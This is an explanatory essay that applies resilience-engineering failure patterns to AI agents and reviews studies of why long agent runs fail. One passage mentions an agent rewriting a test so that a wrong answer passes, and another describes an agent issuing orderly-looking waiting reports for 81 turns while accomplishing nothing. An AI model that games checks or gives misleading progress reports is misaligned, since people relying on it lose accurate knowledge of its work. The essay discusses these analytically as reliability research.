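# Decompensation, working at cross-purposes and getting stuck as failure patterns in AI agents

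## The three ways adaptive systems fail

Decompensation, working at cross-purposes and getting stuck are three ways that adaptive systems fail. An adaptive system is a person, machine, group or organisation that pursues goals by changing its behaviour in response to events. It decompensates when it keeps a growing problem under control, so that little seems wrong, until it runs out of ways to respond and collapses. Its parts work at cross-purposes when each does its own job sensibly but undermines the others' work in the process. It gets stuck when it keeps doing what used to work after the world has changed. The safety researchers David Woods and Matthieu Branlat described all three in 2011, in a book on resilience engineering, the study of how organisations such as hospitals, fire departments and space agencies keep working when events surprise them.

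None of Woods and Branlat's cases involved a language model. AI agents came later, but they also adapt to events, run short of resources and work in teams. Whether they also fail in these three ways is an open question, and judging it requires some knowledge of how agents work and of exactly what Woods and Branlat claimed.

### How an AI agent works

A large language model takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot open a file or send an email, and it keeps no memory between calls. An AI agent is such a model inside a program that calls it repeatedly and carries out the actions the model chooses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, uses the term "agent loop" for the logic that connects the user, the model and the model's tools.

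Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that fails its tests. The surrounding software sends the model this request and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. The model returns a tool call to run the tests. The software runs them, adds the error message to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. The model then returns a call to read the file named in the error message. Next, it edits a line and runs the tests again. The cycle ends when the model produces an answer for the user instead of another tool call, or when the run reaches a limit on steps or spending.

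Engineers call the software around the model the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists its parts as "the loop, tools, context management, and guardrails". The harness is separate from the model. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the Codex harness can run with models other than OpenAI's if they use the same programming interface. An agent's failure may therefore come from the model's choices or from a harness that left out something the model needed.

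That second possibility is always present because of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. As Anthropic points out in its advice to engineers, every pass through the loop adds text that might matter for the next step. The window stays the same size, so the harness has to select what to keep. It may cut old tool results, replace the early part of a run with a summary, or save notes to a file. The model can't use what the harness drops unless a tool can fetch it again. InfoQ notes that OpenAI worked out some of its methods for this only after users reported bugs.

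Anthropic's guidance on testing agents distinguishes a run's trajectory from its outcome. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The outcome is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may say in its last message that it booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Most tests score outcomes, but the three patterns describe how a run unfolds, so identifying them requires the trajectory. For example, two agents may both fail to book a flight, one after forty identical attempts and the other after a single wrong click.

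An agent can also hand parts of a task to other agents, several agents can edit the same files, and people give the instructions, approve risky steps and take over when something goes wrong. "The system" may therefore mean one agent, a team of agents, or agents together with the people who work with them.

### The patterns and their standard examples

Woods and Branlat wrote *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (2011) for people who manage risky work. They argued that an organisation has to anticipate and avoid these patterns, or recognise when it has fallen into one and get out. They briefly defined each pattern and illustrated it with an archetype, a familiar example of the pattern.

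Decompensation is their term for what happens when a system "exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances/challenges cascade". The word comes from medicine. When a weakened heart pumps less blood with each beat, the body compensates by raising the heart rate, narrowing blood vessels and retaining fluid. Blood pressure stays close to normal, so a doctor who watches only the blood pressure sees a stable patient. When the body can no longer compensate, the pressure drops abruptly. Autopilots have hidden similar problems from flight crews. If ice builds up on one wing or an engine slowly loses power, the aircraft starts to roll to one side. The autopilot corrects the roll by holding the controls further and further over, and no alarm sounds. The aircraft flies level until the autopilot reaches the limit of what it can correct. The pilots then have to take over, with little warning, when the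 aircraft is already hard to control.

So the pattern has two phases, and the first hides the need for help. Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, a short piece for a 2016 guide to resilience, describes the danger as adapting too slowly to keep pace with events. A system with plenty of resources can still decompensate if it cannot deploy them in time.

Working at cross-purposes occurs when "roles exhibit behaviour that is locally adaptive but globally maladaptive". The archetype is the tragedy of the commons. For example, each fishing crew takes a little more from a shared fishery because doing so makes sense for that crew, and together they empty it. The crews are competent and may all want the fishery to survive. Woods stresses that the groups undermine goals they all recognise. The conflict can be between equals or between levels of a hierarchy. This pattern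 occurs daily in hospitals. A full ward protects its staff by putting off new admissions, so the patients wait in emergency department beds and the department loses the space it needs for the next ambulance.

A system gets stuck in outdated behaviours when it "over-relies on past successes". The classic case is rote rule-following, in which someone keeps following a procedure after the conditions that made it work no longer hold. Woods's example at the scale of an organisation is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA, under pressure to keep to its schedule, discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

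Persistence alone is not a fault. In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods allows that adapting can mean continuing with the plan, as long as the system can still reassess whether the plan fits. An agent that runs a slow test for the tenth time may therefore be doing the right thing. The 2011 chapter refers to "outdated behaviours", while Woods's later account refers to "outdated approaches" and attributes them to a failure to revise models, meaning working pictures of a situation. This change affects how the pattern can be detected, because an observer can see an agent's behaviour in a trajectory but has to infer the picture behind it. An agent may also drop a failing action while keeping the false assumption that produced it.

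Woods and Branlat hold that the patterns appear in individuals, groups and organisations. A firefighter or a space agency, for example, can get stuck by following a rule for too long. In a milder case, the engineers who build an agent get stuck, even if the symptoms appear in the agent. They design a harness around what the model cannot do on its own, and as Anthropic observes, those assumptions go stale when models improve.

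This ambitious claim rests on a set of cases. Well-chosen cases can show that a pattern occurs at each of these scales, but they cannot show how often it occurs or rule out a fourth way for adaptive systems to fail.

### One fire, three patterns

The chapter's most detailed case is a fire in an apartment building. The first crews to arrive follow the standard procedure for a first-floor fire, in which engine companies bring the water and ladder companies force doors and search for people. One ladder company opens the burning apartment. Another climbs to the floor above to look for residents, which firefighters know is hazardous because heat and smoke rise. Meanwhile, the engine company is supposed to run a hose and put water on the fire.

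The water is late because the engine crew cannot get its vehicle into a good position on a busy street and other difficulties hold up the hose. Everyone else carries on, and the fire now gets air through the open door but no water. As conditions get worse, the incident commander signals "all hands", meaning that every company at the scene is at work and the dispatcher should send more. At almost the same moment, the crew on the floor above radios that it is in trouble, and the commander has nobody left to send. Within a minute, the fire explodes out of the apartment and fills the staircase with flames, cutting off the upstairs crew's way out. The crew has not managed to get into the apartment on its own floor, where it could have taken shelter.

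Woods and Branlat find all three patterns here. The commander's position shows decompensation. He met each demand by committing another crew until none remained, and he called for reinforcements only once he was certain he needed them, too late for them to arrive in time. Fire commanders keep a crew in reserve for this reason and try to avoid "all hands" situations. The case only partly resembles the failing heart, because the heart's compensation hides the decline, whereas this fire was visibly getting worse.

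The ladder company worked at cross-purposes with its colleagues when it opened the door. Opening it was the company's job and the quickest way to reach anyone trapped inside, but it also fed a fire directly beneath those colleagues. In other fires, crews have aimed their hoses at the same blaze from opposite sides, driving heat and smoke towards each other, or have cut off an escape route that another crew was counting on.

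The procedure was good as long as water arrived at about the time the door opened. The hose was delayed, but the crews got stuck following the procedure as if the water would still arrive on time.

The three patterns occurred together in this fire, but they have different remedies, which is some evidence that they are distinct. The crews kept to a procedure after its precondition had lapsed, which set one crew's work against another's safety, and the fire then outgrew the commander's reserves. A sceptic could say that if one open door is evidence for all three patterns, the labels are loose enough to fit any bad day. Yet each remedy would have left part of the problem unsolved. With a crew in reserve, the commander would have had someone to send upstairs, but the door would still have been open. A radio call from the engine crew to say that it had no water would have given the ladder company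 a reason to wait, but that company would also have had to be prepared to depart from the procedure.

### The theory of graceful extensibility

Woods published a theory to explain such cases in 2018, seven years after the three patterns were described. He already knew the patterns when he wrote it, so it is no surprise that the theory fits them. A real test must use cases he had not seen.

Graceful extensibility is the opposite of brittleness. The contrast comes from materials science, where a glass rod bears a growing load with no visible change and then snaps. A brittle system likewise performs well within its limits and fails suddenly when events reach or pass them. A gracefully extensible system stretches to handle those events. For example, an emergency department can keep working after a disaster with mass casualties by opening other rooms, calling in staff from elsewhere and changing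 the order in which it treats people. Woods adds that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise.

The theory assumes that resources are finite and that things change, which Woods called unavoidable facts about the universe in an interview, Increment's *Dr. David D. Woods*. Finite resources limit what any system can handle, and continuing change will sooner or later produce events outside those limits. A surprise in Woods's sense is more than a rare event because it exposes a mistake in the system's picture of the world, one that better estimates of how often known events occur would not have corrected.

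The theory uses capacity for manoeuvre, the range of responses a system still has available for further demands, to describe how close the system is to its limits. Each ongoing problem takes up some of that range, and the system is saturated when none is left. The risk of saturation rises as the remaining range shrinks relative to the demands that ongoing and coming events will make. A fire commander with one idle crew at a dying fire is at less risk than one with two idle crews at a spreading fire. In this theory, brittleness is having too little graceful extensibility to manage the risk of saturation.

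For an AI agent, *R* could include the free space in its context window, the steps and money left before the harness stops it, and the approaches it has not yet tried. These do not add up to a single number, and Woods offers no unit for measuring capacity for manoeuvre. The letters above are shorthand for his comparison of the two quantities, and nobody can yet calculate with them.

Woods sets out the theory in ten statements, which he calls proto-theorems and derives from the two assumptions. He argues for them in prose, without mathematical proof, and they still need testing against evidence. They fall into three groups.

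| Group | Proto-theorems, in short |
|---|---|
| Managing the risk of saturation | Every unit's capacity to adapt is finite. Events will occur outside its limits. Every unit therefore needs some means of extending its capacity when demands threaten to exhaust it. |
| Networks of adaptive units | No unit has enough range to manage the risk alone. Neighbouring units can extend or constrict one another's capacity. As units pursue their own goals, they change the pressures on others, which then strike a different balance among their goals. |
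| Outmanoeuvring constraints | Units perform differently near saturation than far from it, and need capacity for both conditions. No place in the network is best for seeing everything. Every viewpoint hides something, and comparing viewpoints helps. Units misjudge their own and others' capacity unless they keep checking. |

Each group accounts for one of the patterns. Decompensation happens when demands grow faster than a unit (a person, a team or an entire organisation) can extend its capacity. Units work at cross-purposes when one protects its own capacity for manoeuvre in a way that reduces a neighbour's, as the full hospital ward does. A unit gets stuck when it stops checking its estimate of what it can do, so it doesn't notice when responses that once worked become outdated.

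Much of the argument depends on the claim that no unit can manage alone. If every unit has limits and events eventually exceed them, the extra capacity has to come from neighbours that have some to spare. In Woods's account, a unit that helps another gives up time and attention that its own work needs, and trusts the other to return the favour. A unit that answers only for its own results therefore has good reason to refuse. This closely connects decompensation in one unit with cross-purposes between units, because whether a unit at its limit collapses or recovers depends on what its neighbours do.

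Each unit also faces a conflict between everyday efficiency and reserves for a crisis, because resources used for one are unavailable for the other. The spare capacity that saves the unit in a crisis looks like waste on an ordinary day. Capable people make this trade-off harder to see, because they spot bottlenecks early and fill the gaps. Managers who see only that the work runs smoothly then cut the slack that made this possible. Woods regards this as a common route to brittleness, in which an organisation improves by its usual measures until it suddenly collapses.

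Woods pairs each pattern with an ability that counters it. Anticipation counters decompensation, because a system that notices signs of developing trouble early can start adapting before its reserves run out. Synchronising counters working at cross-purposes, because people in different roles and at different levels adjust how they coordinate as events speed up. Proactive learning counters getting stuck, because the system revises its picture of the world before a failure forces it to, partly by studying surprises that someone caught in time, which most organisations never investigate. Woods also lists readiness to respond, which means having resources prepared in advance that the system can deploy at once, as a counter to brittleness in general.

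In Woods's account, people supply these abilities. He calls catching and repairing breakdowns "a fundamentally human capability", and he attributes the success of organisations to responsible people who make up for the limits of plans and automation. But his theory covers adaptive units at any scale, and its two assumptions don't restrict them to humans. An AI agent could count as such a unit, one that may or may not anticipate, coordinate and learn. It could equally count as automation like the autopilot, whose limits somebody else has to notice. Someone who takes the first view will look for the three patterns in the agent's trajectory, while someone who takes the second will look at the moment when the agent's work passes back to the people who depend on it. Woods discussed AI agents in a 2025 talk.

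## What decompensation is, and how it differs from accumulating error

Like the failing heart and the iced-up aircraft, an agent that works well for two hours and then wrecks its task may have compensated for a growing problem until it no longer could. It may also have had bad luck at step 90, or made a fatal mistake at step 3 that nobody noticed. Decompensation explains the failure only if four conditions hold:

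1. A disturbance grows over time.
2. The system has a response that offsets the disturbance, and the response has a limit.
3. While the response works, results look normal and so mask the strain.
4. Once the response reaches its limit, the system loses control suddenly, much faster than the disturbance was growing.

The last two conditions exclude many cases. A help desk whose queue grows a little every day is overloaded, but everyone can see the backlog and nothing collapses. The visibly growing apartment fire meets every condition except the third.

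### A worked example

Suppose a controller has to cancel a disturbance that starts at 1 unit and grows by 1 unit each step. It can cancel up to 10 units at first, and whatever it fails to cancel is error. Each unit of error reduces its capacity by one unit before the next step, much as an aircraft that has already rolled is harder to level.

| Step | Disturbance | Capacity | Capacity in use | Visible error |
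|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 100% | 3 |
| 13 | 13 | 6 | 100% | 7 |
| 14 | 14 | 0 | none left | 14 |

Someone who measures only error sees ten perfect steps and then a collapse within four. But effort rises in equal increments from 10% to 100% of capacity over those ten steps, so someone measuring it could work out at step 5 when the capacity will run out.

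The collapse is sudden because each error reduces capacity. If capacity had stayed at 10, the errors from step 11 would have been 1, 2, 3 and 4, a steady increase that leaves time to react. The same feedback makes the limit sharp. If the disturbance stops growing at 10, the controller holds it indefinitely, at full effort and with no error, but if it stops at 11, the errors run 1, 2, 4, 8 and 11, and the controller loses control completely.

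The timing of help matters as much as the amount. If a helper who can cancel 5 more units arrives before step 11, the first error doesn't occur until step 16. If the same helper arrives at step 13, the errors are 2, 5, 11 and 16, and by step 16 the two together cancel nothing.

The example simplifies by giving the controller a fixed, known limit. Woods warns that the limits of real systems keep changing. An observer can often measure a real system's effort but can seldom say what percentage of capacity it represents.

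### Falling behind the pace of events

A second example illustrates the slow adaptation that Woods warns of. A controller can cancel up to 100 units of disturbance but can raise its response by only 2 units per step, and the disturbance grows faster with each step. Over five steps the disturbance reaches 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. The response reaches 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which leaves errors of 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6. At the fifth step 91% of the capacity is still unused, so measuring spare capacity would give no warning. The useful signal is how fast the response is rising, because that rate reached its maximum at the second step, before any error appeared.

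An agent that maintains a web service could fail in this way. Suppose it needs several minutes to read the logs, find a fault and prepare a repair. If new faults arrive faster than that, the service will have changed by the time each repair is ready, and the repair will no longer fit it, even if the agent has plenty of money and context left.

### Compounding error

The usual explanation for why agents fail at long tasks needs neither a growing disturbance nor a limited response. If a task has *n* steps, every step must be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p* regardless of the others, then

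P(success) = pⁿ

With 99% reliability per step, the agent completes 50 steps about 61% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. The chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*).

If an agent has a constant 1% chance of failing at each step, its success rate falls as tasks get longer, although no individual run deteriorates. After 99 correct steps, its chance of failing at the next is still 1%. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant risk roughly explained results from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. If it has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord took the good fit as a sign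 that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Allowing the risk to vary gives a more general formula. If *h*ₜ is the risk of failing at step *t* for a run that has not yet failed, the chance of surviving *n* steps is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Risk is constant when every *h* is the same. Under decompensation, risk should stay close to zero for a long stretch and then rise steeply. Several works suggest that constant risk is too simple for agents. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that, for most models, success falls faster with length than the formula predicts, and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step falls within long runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

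A rising risk of failure is not enough to count as decompensation, and a small model from Wang and colleagues helps show why. In their model, a run is clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, while a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing and some chance of recovering. Without recovery, about one run in ten gets through 100 steps without failing. With a 25% chance of recovery per step, about six in ten do.

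Every run in this model starts clean, so the risk of failure begins at zero. It then rises as contaminated runs accumulate, and without recovery it levels off at 3% per step. When recovery is possible, a contaminated run is as likely to recover at step 100 as at step 2. In a model of decompensation, the chance of recovery would shrink as the run goes on, because earlier repairs used up something that later repairs need.

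A graph of success against task length also can't settle which kind of risk an agent faces. Ord gave up the idea of a constant rate in 2026, after later fits to such graphs seemed to show the risk declining as a task goes on. Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that these graphs can never rule out a risk that rises within each task, because they pool tasks of unequal difficulty. Most successes on the longest tasks come from tasks that are easy for their length, so the pooled curve flattens out regardless of how the risk changes within a single run.

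A better way to test whether the risk of error stays constant is to run one task many times and check each run halfway through. If 90% of runs are still correct at step 24 and the risk is constant, 81% should still be correct at step 48, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A much lower figure means the second half was riskier than the first. Zhao applied this test to two open models working through long chains of small calculations, and both went wrong more often in the second half than they would have at constant risk.

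### Tasks that were too hard, and single fatal mistakes

Some agents fail without ever having had the problem under control. An agent that has to repair a program without access to the faulty file may try many things, use a lot of resources and write confident progress notes before it gives up. Its effort rises, as in decompensation, but that effort never offset the problem. A fresh agent given the same task also fails.

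Zhao's main experiment distinguishes steps that are hard in themselves from steps that become hard in a long task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 24-step and 48-step calculations whose first 24 steps were identical. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, so they were within its ability. It got them right in only 573 of 800 runs of the long task. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the failure rate fell to that of a short task.

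Most of the effect on the first 24 steps came from the prompt, although the pattern looks like exhaustion followed by recovery. The longer task came with longer lists of numbers, and the model had to find its place in them from the first step. A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, showed the same drop, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it. A heavier load at the start can make the same steps harder without performance deteriorating during the task. The experiment also involved no tools or environment, so it shows a way to study agents more than it shows how they behave.

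A single fatal mistake is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because its consequences may appear long afterward. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask Alex Turner, a colleague in a simulated software company, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Its reports looked orderly until the run ended with nothing done, but this was not decompensation, because the agent was not offsetting any problem while it waited.

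Such delays are common in their data. They had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the original error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67% of the run's length. In 72% of all 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. No human checked the annotations, although the model placed the error within one step of an independent human label in 59% of the 88 runs. If the figures are roughly right, a long quiet stretch before a failure often means that the agents ignored a problem, whereas in decompensation they would have been working to contain it.

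### What could play each part in an AI agent

The disturbance in an agent's run could be a buildup of unresolved errors or conflicting information. Suppose a coding agent misunderstands the format of a file early on. Later code clashes with the real format, so the agent adds a workaround. This repair makes the problem grow, because the next piece of code has to fit both the format and the workaround.

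An agent could run out of free context or budget, both of which are easy to measure. It could also lose its ability to repair, meaning that it can no longer find the cause of a new fault among everything it has already changed, and no counter shows this. Reaching a limit is weak evidence of decompensation by itself, because a harness may stop a healthy run at its 200th step. An agent that spent 150 of those 200 steps on workarounds, however, has used up its capacity in the sense meant here.

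Plausible output or a passing test could mask the problem, but how the test came to pass matters. An autopilot compensating for ice on one wing does keep the aircraft level. An agent that adds a special case so that the program gives the right answer for the tested input has done something similar, but only for that input. An agent that rewrites the test to accept a wrong answer has only hidden the failure. Its results were bad all along, though their discovery may look like a collapse to people who had read only the test report.

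Programming over several stages may be an example of the whole pattern. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents built on 15 models, all since superseded, wrote programs and then extended their own code to meet a series of new specifications. From the first stage to the last, the average cost of a stage rose 2.2 times, and in 77% of the runs, more of the program's complexity became concentrated in functions that were already complicated. Yet the pass rate on one broad set of hidden tests fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%. The agents began each stage without the earlier conversation, so whatever built up was in the code, not in the context window.

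This resembles rising effort behind steady results, but the decline was barely hidden. The pass rate on the core tests, which cover what the specification states or shows outright, fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, so anyone who ran them would have noticed. Later stages may also have been inherently harder, which would raise the cost and lower the pass rate without any exhaustion.

Averaging across runs can produce the pattern by accident, making a model look as if it is working harder to hold its results. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in one of the numbers that make up a model and left the damage in place for the entire run. On a set of smart-home tasks, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, while the average amount of text generated rose by 51%. A few runs that had broken down completely pulled up the average.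 Across the study's three benchmarks, 96% of the extra text came from runs in which the model repeated a single token until it hit a limit.

Rubey and colleagues did find real compensation in tasks with several turns. Agents sometimes noticed that a malformed tool call had changed nothing, or compared the call with the tool's required format, and then issued a correct one. Depending on the model, 3% to 26% of runs with such an error still completed the task. However, the damage stayed constant, so the first condition for decompensation was not met.

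### Telling the explanations apart

Distinguishing decompensation from accumulating error requires measuring both effort and results within individual runs. Effort might be the tokens, retries or repairs the agent needs for each unit of progress. Restarting the run partway from a state that someone has checked and corrected provides a second observation.

| Explanation | Before the failure | After a restart from a correct state |
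|---|---|---|
| Decompensation | Effort per unit of progress climbs while results hold | Effort and results both return to normal |
| Compounding error | Effort stays level, and the risk per step is constant | The risk per step is the same as before |
| Task too hard | Results are poor from the start, or effort achieves nothing | The agent fails again |
| Single fatal mistake | Effort stays level, and one step accounts for the outcome | The agent succeeds if the restart removes that mistake |

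A restart can rescue a run from either decompensation or a single fatal mistake, so distinguishing them takes another test. Correcting one step is enough to rescue a run from a single fatal mistake, but during decompensation, correcting any one of the many small problems only delays the collapse. In the worked example, permanently removing one unit of disturbance moves the first error from step 11 to step 12. An experimenter could also give the same relief to matched runs at different times, for example by clearing up half of the unresolved errors. If the agent is decompensating, relief during the quiet phase should prevent the collapse or delay it for a long time, while the same relief after the first visible errors should help much less.

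## Why long agent runs collapse late

Several large studies have followed AI agents through long tasks. None of these studies both measured the effort behind each unit of progress and restarted failed runs from a corrected state, so none can confirm that an agent decompensated. Each is relevant to at least one of the four conditions for decompensation: a growing disturbance, a limited response that offsets it, normal-looking results in the meantime, and a sudden loss of control.

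Most of these studies compare short tasks with long ones. An agent can fail a hundred-step task at step two, so a low score on long tasks doesn't mean that agents work well for hours and then collapse.

### Longer tasks and lower scores

The largest comparison, in *Beyond pass@1*, covers 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each would take a person between under five minutes and over two hours. Ten open models, none among today's leaders, attempted each task three times under each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs. Each task has three to six weighted subtasks, and an agent's score is the total weight of the subtasks it gets right.

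On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for the shortest group to 0.44 for the longest, while on document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Much of the difference may come from measuring length in human time. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task that takes a person the same time needs 15 to 25. With 98% reliability per call, an agent would complete six calls 89% of the time and 20 calls 67% of the time. Compounding error therefore explains at least the direction of the gap, without assuming that the agent exhausts any resource.

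Some failures on the long tasks also came too early for decompensation, because the runs had little or no quiet phase in which the agent could have been holding a problem off. The share of runs that ended before the agent had finished the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. The paper attributes this to agents' tendency to persist in a mistake once they make one, but the longest tasks may simply have harder beginnings.

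One of the two harnesses gave the agent a scratchpad, whose contents reappeared in every prompt. Notes should help if agents fail because they lose track of earlier work, but on the two longer groups of tasks, no model scored higher with the scratchpad, and Kimi K2.5 dropped from 0.85 to 0.71. However, writing notes used up steps, and the growing notes took up space in the context window. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using this kind of scratchpad than against the idea that agents run short of memory.

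### What the meltdown measure detects

The same paper reports "meltdown" in up to 19% of a model's runs on the longest tasks. It describes meltdown as a shift from coherent, if mistaken, progress to incoherent behaviour, such as looping, contradicting earlier observations or inventing tool results. The measure behind the 19% figure detects something other than the sudden loss of control in decompensation, although the paper's description of meltdown resembles it.

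The measure is the entropy of an agent's last five tool calls, which is higher the more evenly the agent spreads them over different tools:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the five calls that went to tool *i*. A meltdown begins at the first step where H exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier.

| The last five calls | Entropy in bits | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
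| One tool, five times | 0 | No |
| Two tools, used 3 and 2 times | 0.97 | No |
| Three tools, used 2, 2 and 1 times | 1.52 | No |
| Four tools, one of them used twice | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

With natural logarithms, another common choice, the last figure is 1.61. That is below 1.711, so anyone who mixed up the units would conclude that the alarm can never go off.

In practice, the alarm goes off when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls after a less varied stretch. An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, looks up an error message on the web, writes a correction and runs the tests gets the maximum score, although this is a sensible way to repair a program. An agent that repeats the same search until its budget runs out scores zero. The formula uses only the names of the tools, so it doesn't measure whether the calls made sense or achieved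 anything. The harness also stops any run in which the agent makes the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps, which removes the simplest loops.

This casts doubt on what the paper calls a paradox. The two models with the best scores on the longest tasks, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3, also had the most meltdowns there, at 13% and 19%, while no other model exceeded 4%. The paper attributes this to strong models trying ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral into calling one tool repeatedly with small variations. But such a spiral would lower the entropy. A simpler explanation is that stronger models switch between tools more often. For now, the 19% for DeepSeek V3 can only be read as a rate of varied tool use, some of which may be disorder. The model's median alarm came at step 17, and comparing the later success of flagged and unflagged runs at that step would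 help show whether anything had gone wrong.

### Constant risk and falling accuracy

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* used artificial tasks whose number of steps could be set exactly. It covered 10,664 runs from nine models, all now old. In three of the four kinds of task, the model received a series of operations and had to update account balances, follow a variable through repeated reassignments, or apply edits to a short string. In the fourth, an agent followed a hidden chain in which each tool call revealed only the next link.

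The study's main finding is that success decays geometrically, following the pⁿ curve that a constant risk per step produces. This curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. But the study also reports that risk accelerates during a run, because average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third.

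Taken literally, the two statements conflict, but accuracy can fall even when the risk of a first error stays constant. Suppose an agent has a 3% risk of making its first error at every step, and every step after that error is wrong. Over a 30-step task, on average 85% of the first ten steps will be right, but only 46% of the last ten. Accuracy falls because fewer runs are still error-free, although the risk to each of those runs is still 3% per step.

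The study supports this reading, because its agents rarely recovered after an error. Both findings are consistent with compounding error, in which the risk of a first error stays constant, the share of error-free runs keeps shrinking, and the damage from an error lasts. Decompensation would require the risk of a first error to rise as a run goes on, which the drop from 58% to 44% does not establish.

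The study's projections for real work need more caution. The study gives an average reliability of 61% per step and projects 42% success for eight-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Averaging success over models and tasks with very different reliabilities could produce the higher figure. It would also flatten the curve, much as pooling did in the graphs Zhao analysed.

### Limiting the context

The capacity that runs out could be space in the context window. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tested this by presenting the same operations from the first three kinds of task in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history and a summary of the current state, and all at once in a single prompt.

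Shortening the history made the decline steeper, which suggests that crowding wasn't the main cause. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with the shortened one. An agent that began with an 80% chance of success would have about a 52% chance after three doublings at the first rate and 34% at the second. With everything in one prompt, success started lower but declined at nearly the same rate as with the full history.

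This result is also consistent with a constant risk of failure at each step. If losing part of the history makes every step less reliable, the decline will be steeper even if the risk doesn't rise during the run. The shortened history may also have made errors harder to correct, since a mistake can be carried over after the evidence against it has been dropped.

*The Horizon Gap* separates three things: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can take in at once, and what information the system retains. The experiment reduced how much text the model could take in at once, but this also reduced what the system retained. The experiment makes crowding an unlikely explanation for failures on these tasks, which had at most 32 operations, but it doesn't establish what happens after hundreds of tool calls that each return pages of text.

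### Success that holds and then drops

Constant risk fits the hidden-chain task less well. An agent built on Qwen2.5-72B followed eight links in 87% of its runs. If risk were constant, it would follow sixteen links in about 76% of runs (0.87 × 0.87), but it did so in only 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, where constant risk predicts 45%. All the published rates for this task are multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on about 15 runs. Even with so few runs, the Qwen agent's result is hard to explain by chance, since it succeeded about twice and constant risk predicts about eleven successes.

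Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, found sharp drops more widely. Their benchmark, HORIZON, tests agents on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one, and collected more than 3,100 runs from agents built on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. As tasks grew longer, success at first stayed roughly stable or declined slowly, then fell steeply. The steep fall came after very little lengthening in web and robot tasks, but took more lengthening in operating-system and database tasks.

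The longer sets in HORIZON include all the tasks from the shorter ones, which can make the drop in success look gentler than it is. If half the tasks in a set carry over from the previous level and agents still complete 80% of them, an average success rate of 45% means they complete only 10% of the new tasks.

A success rate that stays high and then drops can still come from constant risk per step if each level adds more steps than the last. With 98% reliability per step, success at 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps is 92%, 85%, 72%, 52% and 27%. Plotted at equal intervals, those figures look like a plateau followed by a collapse. This matters for HORIZON because its levels count subtasks, and the number of actions in each subtask varies. It matters less for the operating-system tasks, where a level typically adds one or two permission checks. When steps grow this evenly, constant risk would cause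 the largest drops at the first levels.

Some of these drops therefore probably reflect a risk that grows with task length. But they come from comparing different tasks, and a longer task may be harder from its first step, as Zhao's longer lists of numbers were. The failures that Wang, Bai and colleagues examined don't point clearly to exhaustion either. A language model sorted them into seven categories, agreeing closely with a human on a trial set of 40. Planning errors were prominent, and they often arose early and affected everything that followed. Forgetting was another common category. In one example, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables, and the agent later proposes deleting an index on them during a clean-up. The instruction was still in the context window, so a lack of room doesn't explain the failure.

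### Errors that come in bursts

Deciding between these explanations requires looking inside the runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,518 runs from software engineering, computer use through a terminal, and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and in the first two domains every step is also labelled right or wrong. A step counts as wrong if the agent committed to a decision that was mistaken given the evidence it had and that led away from any solution.

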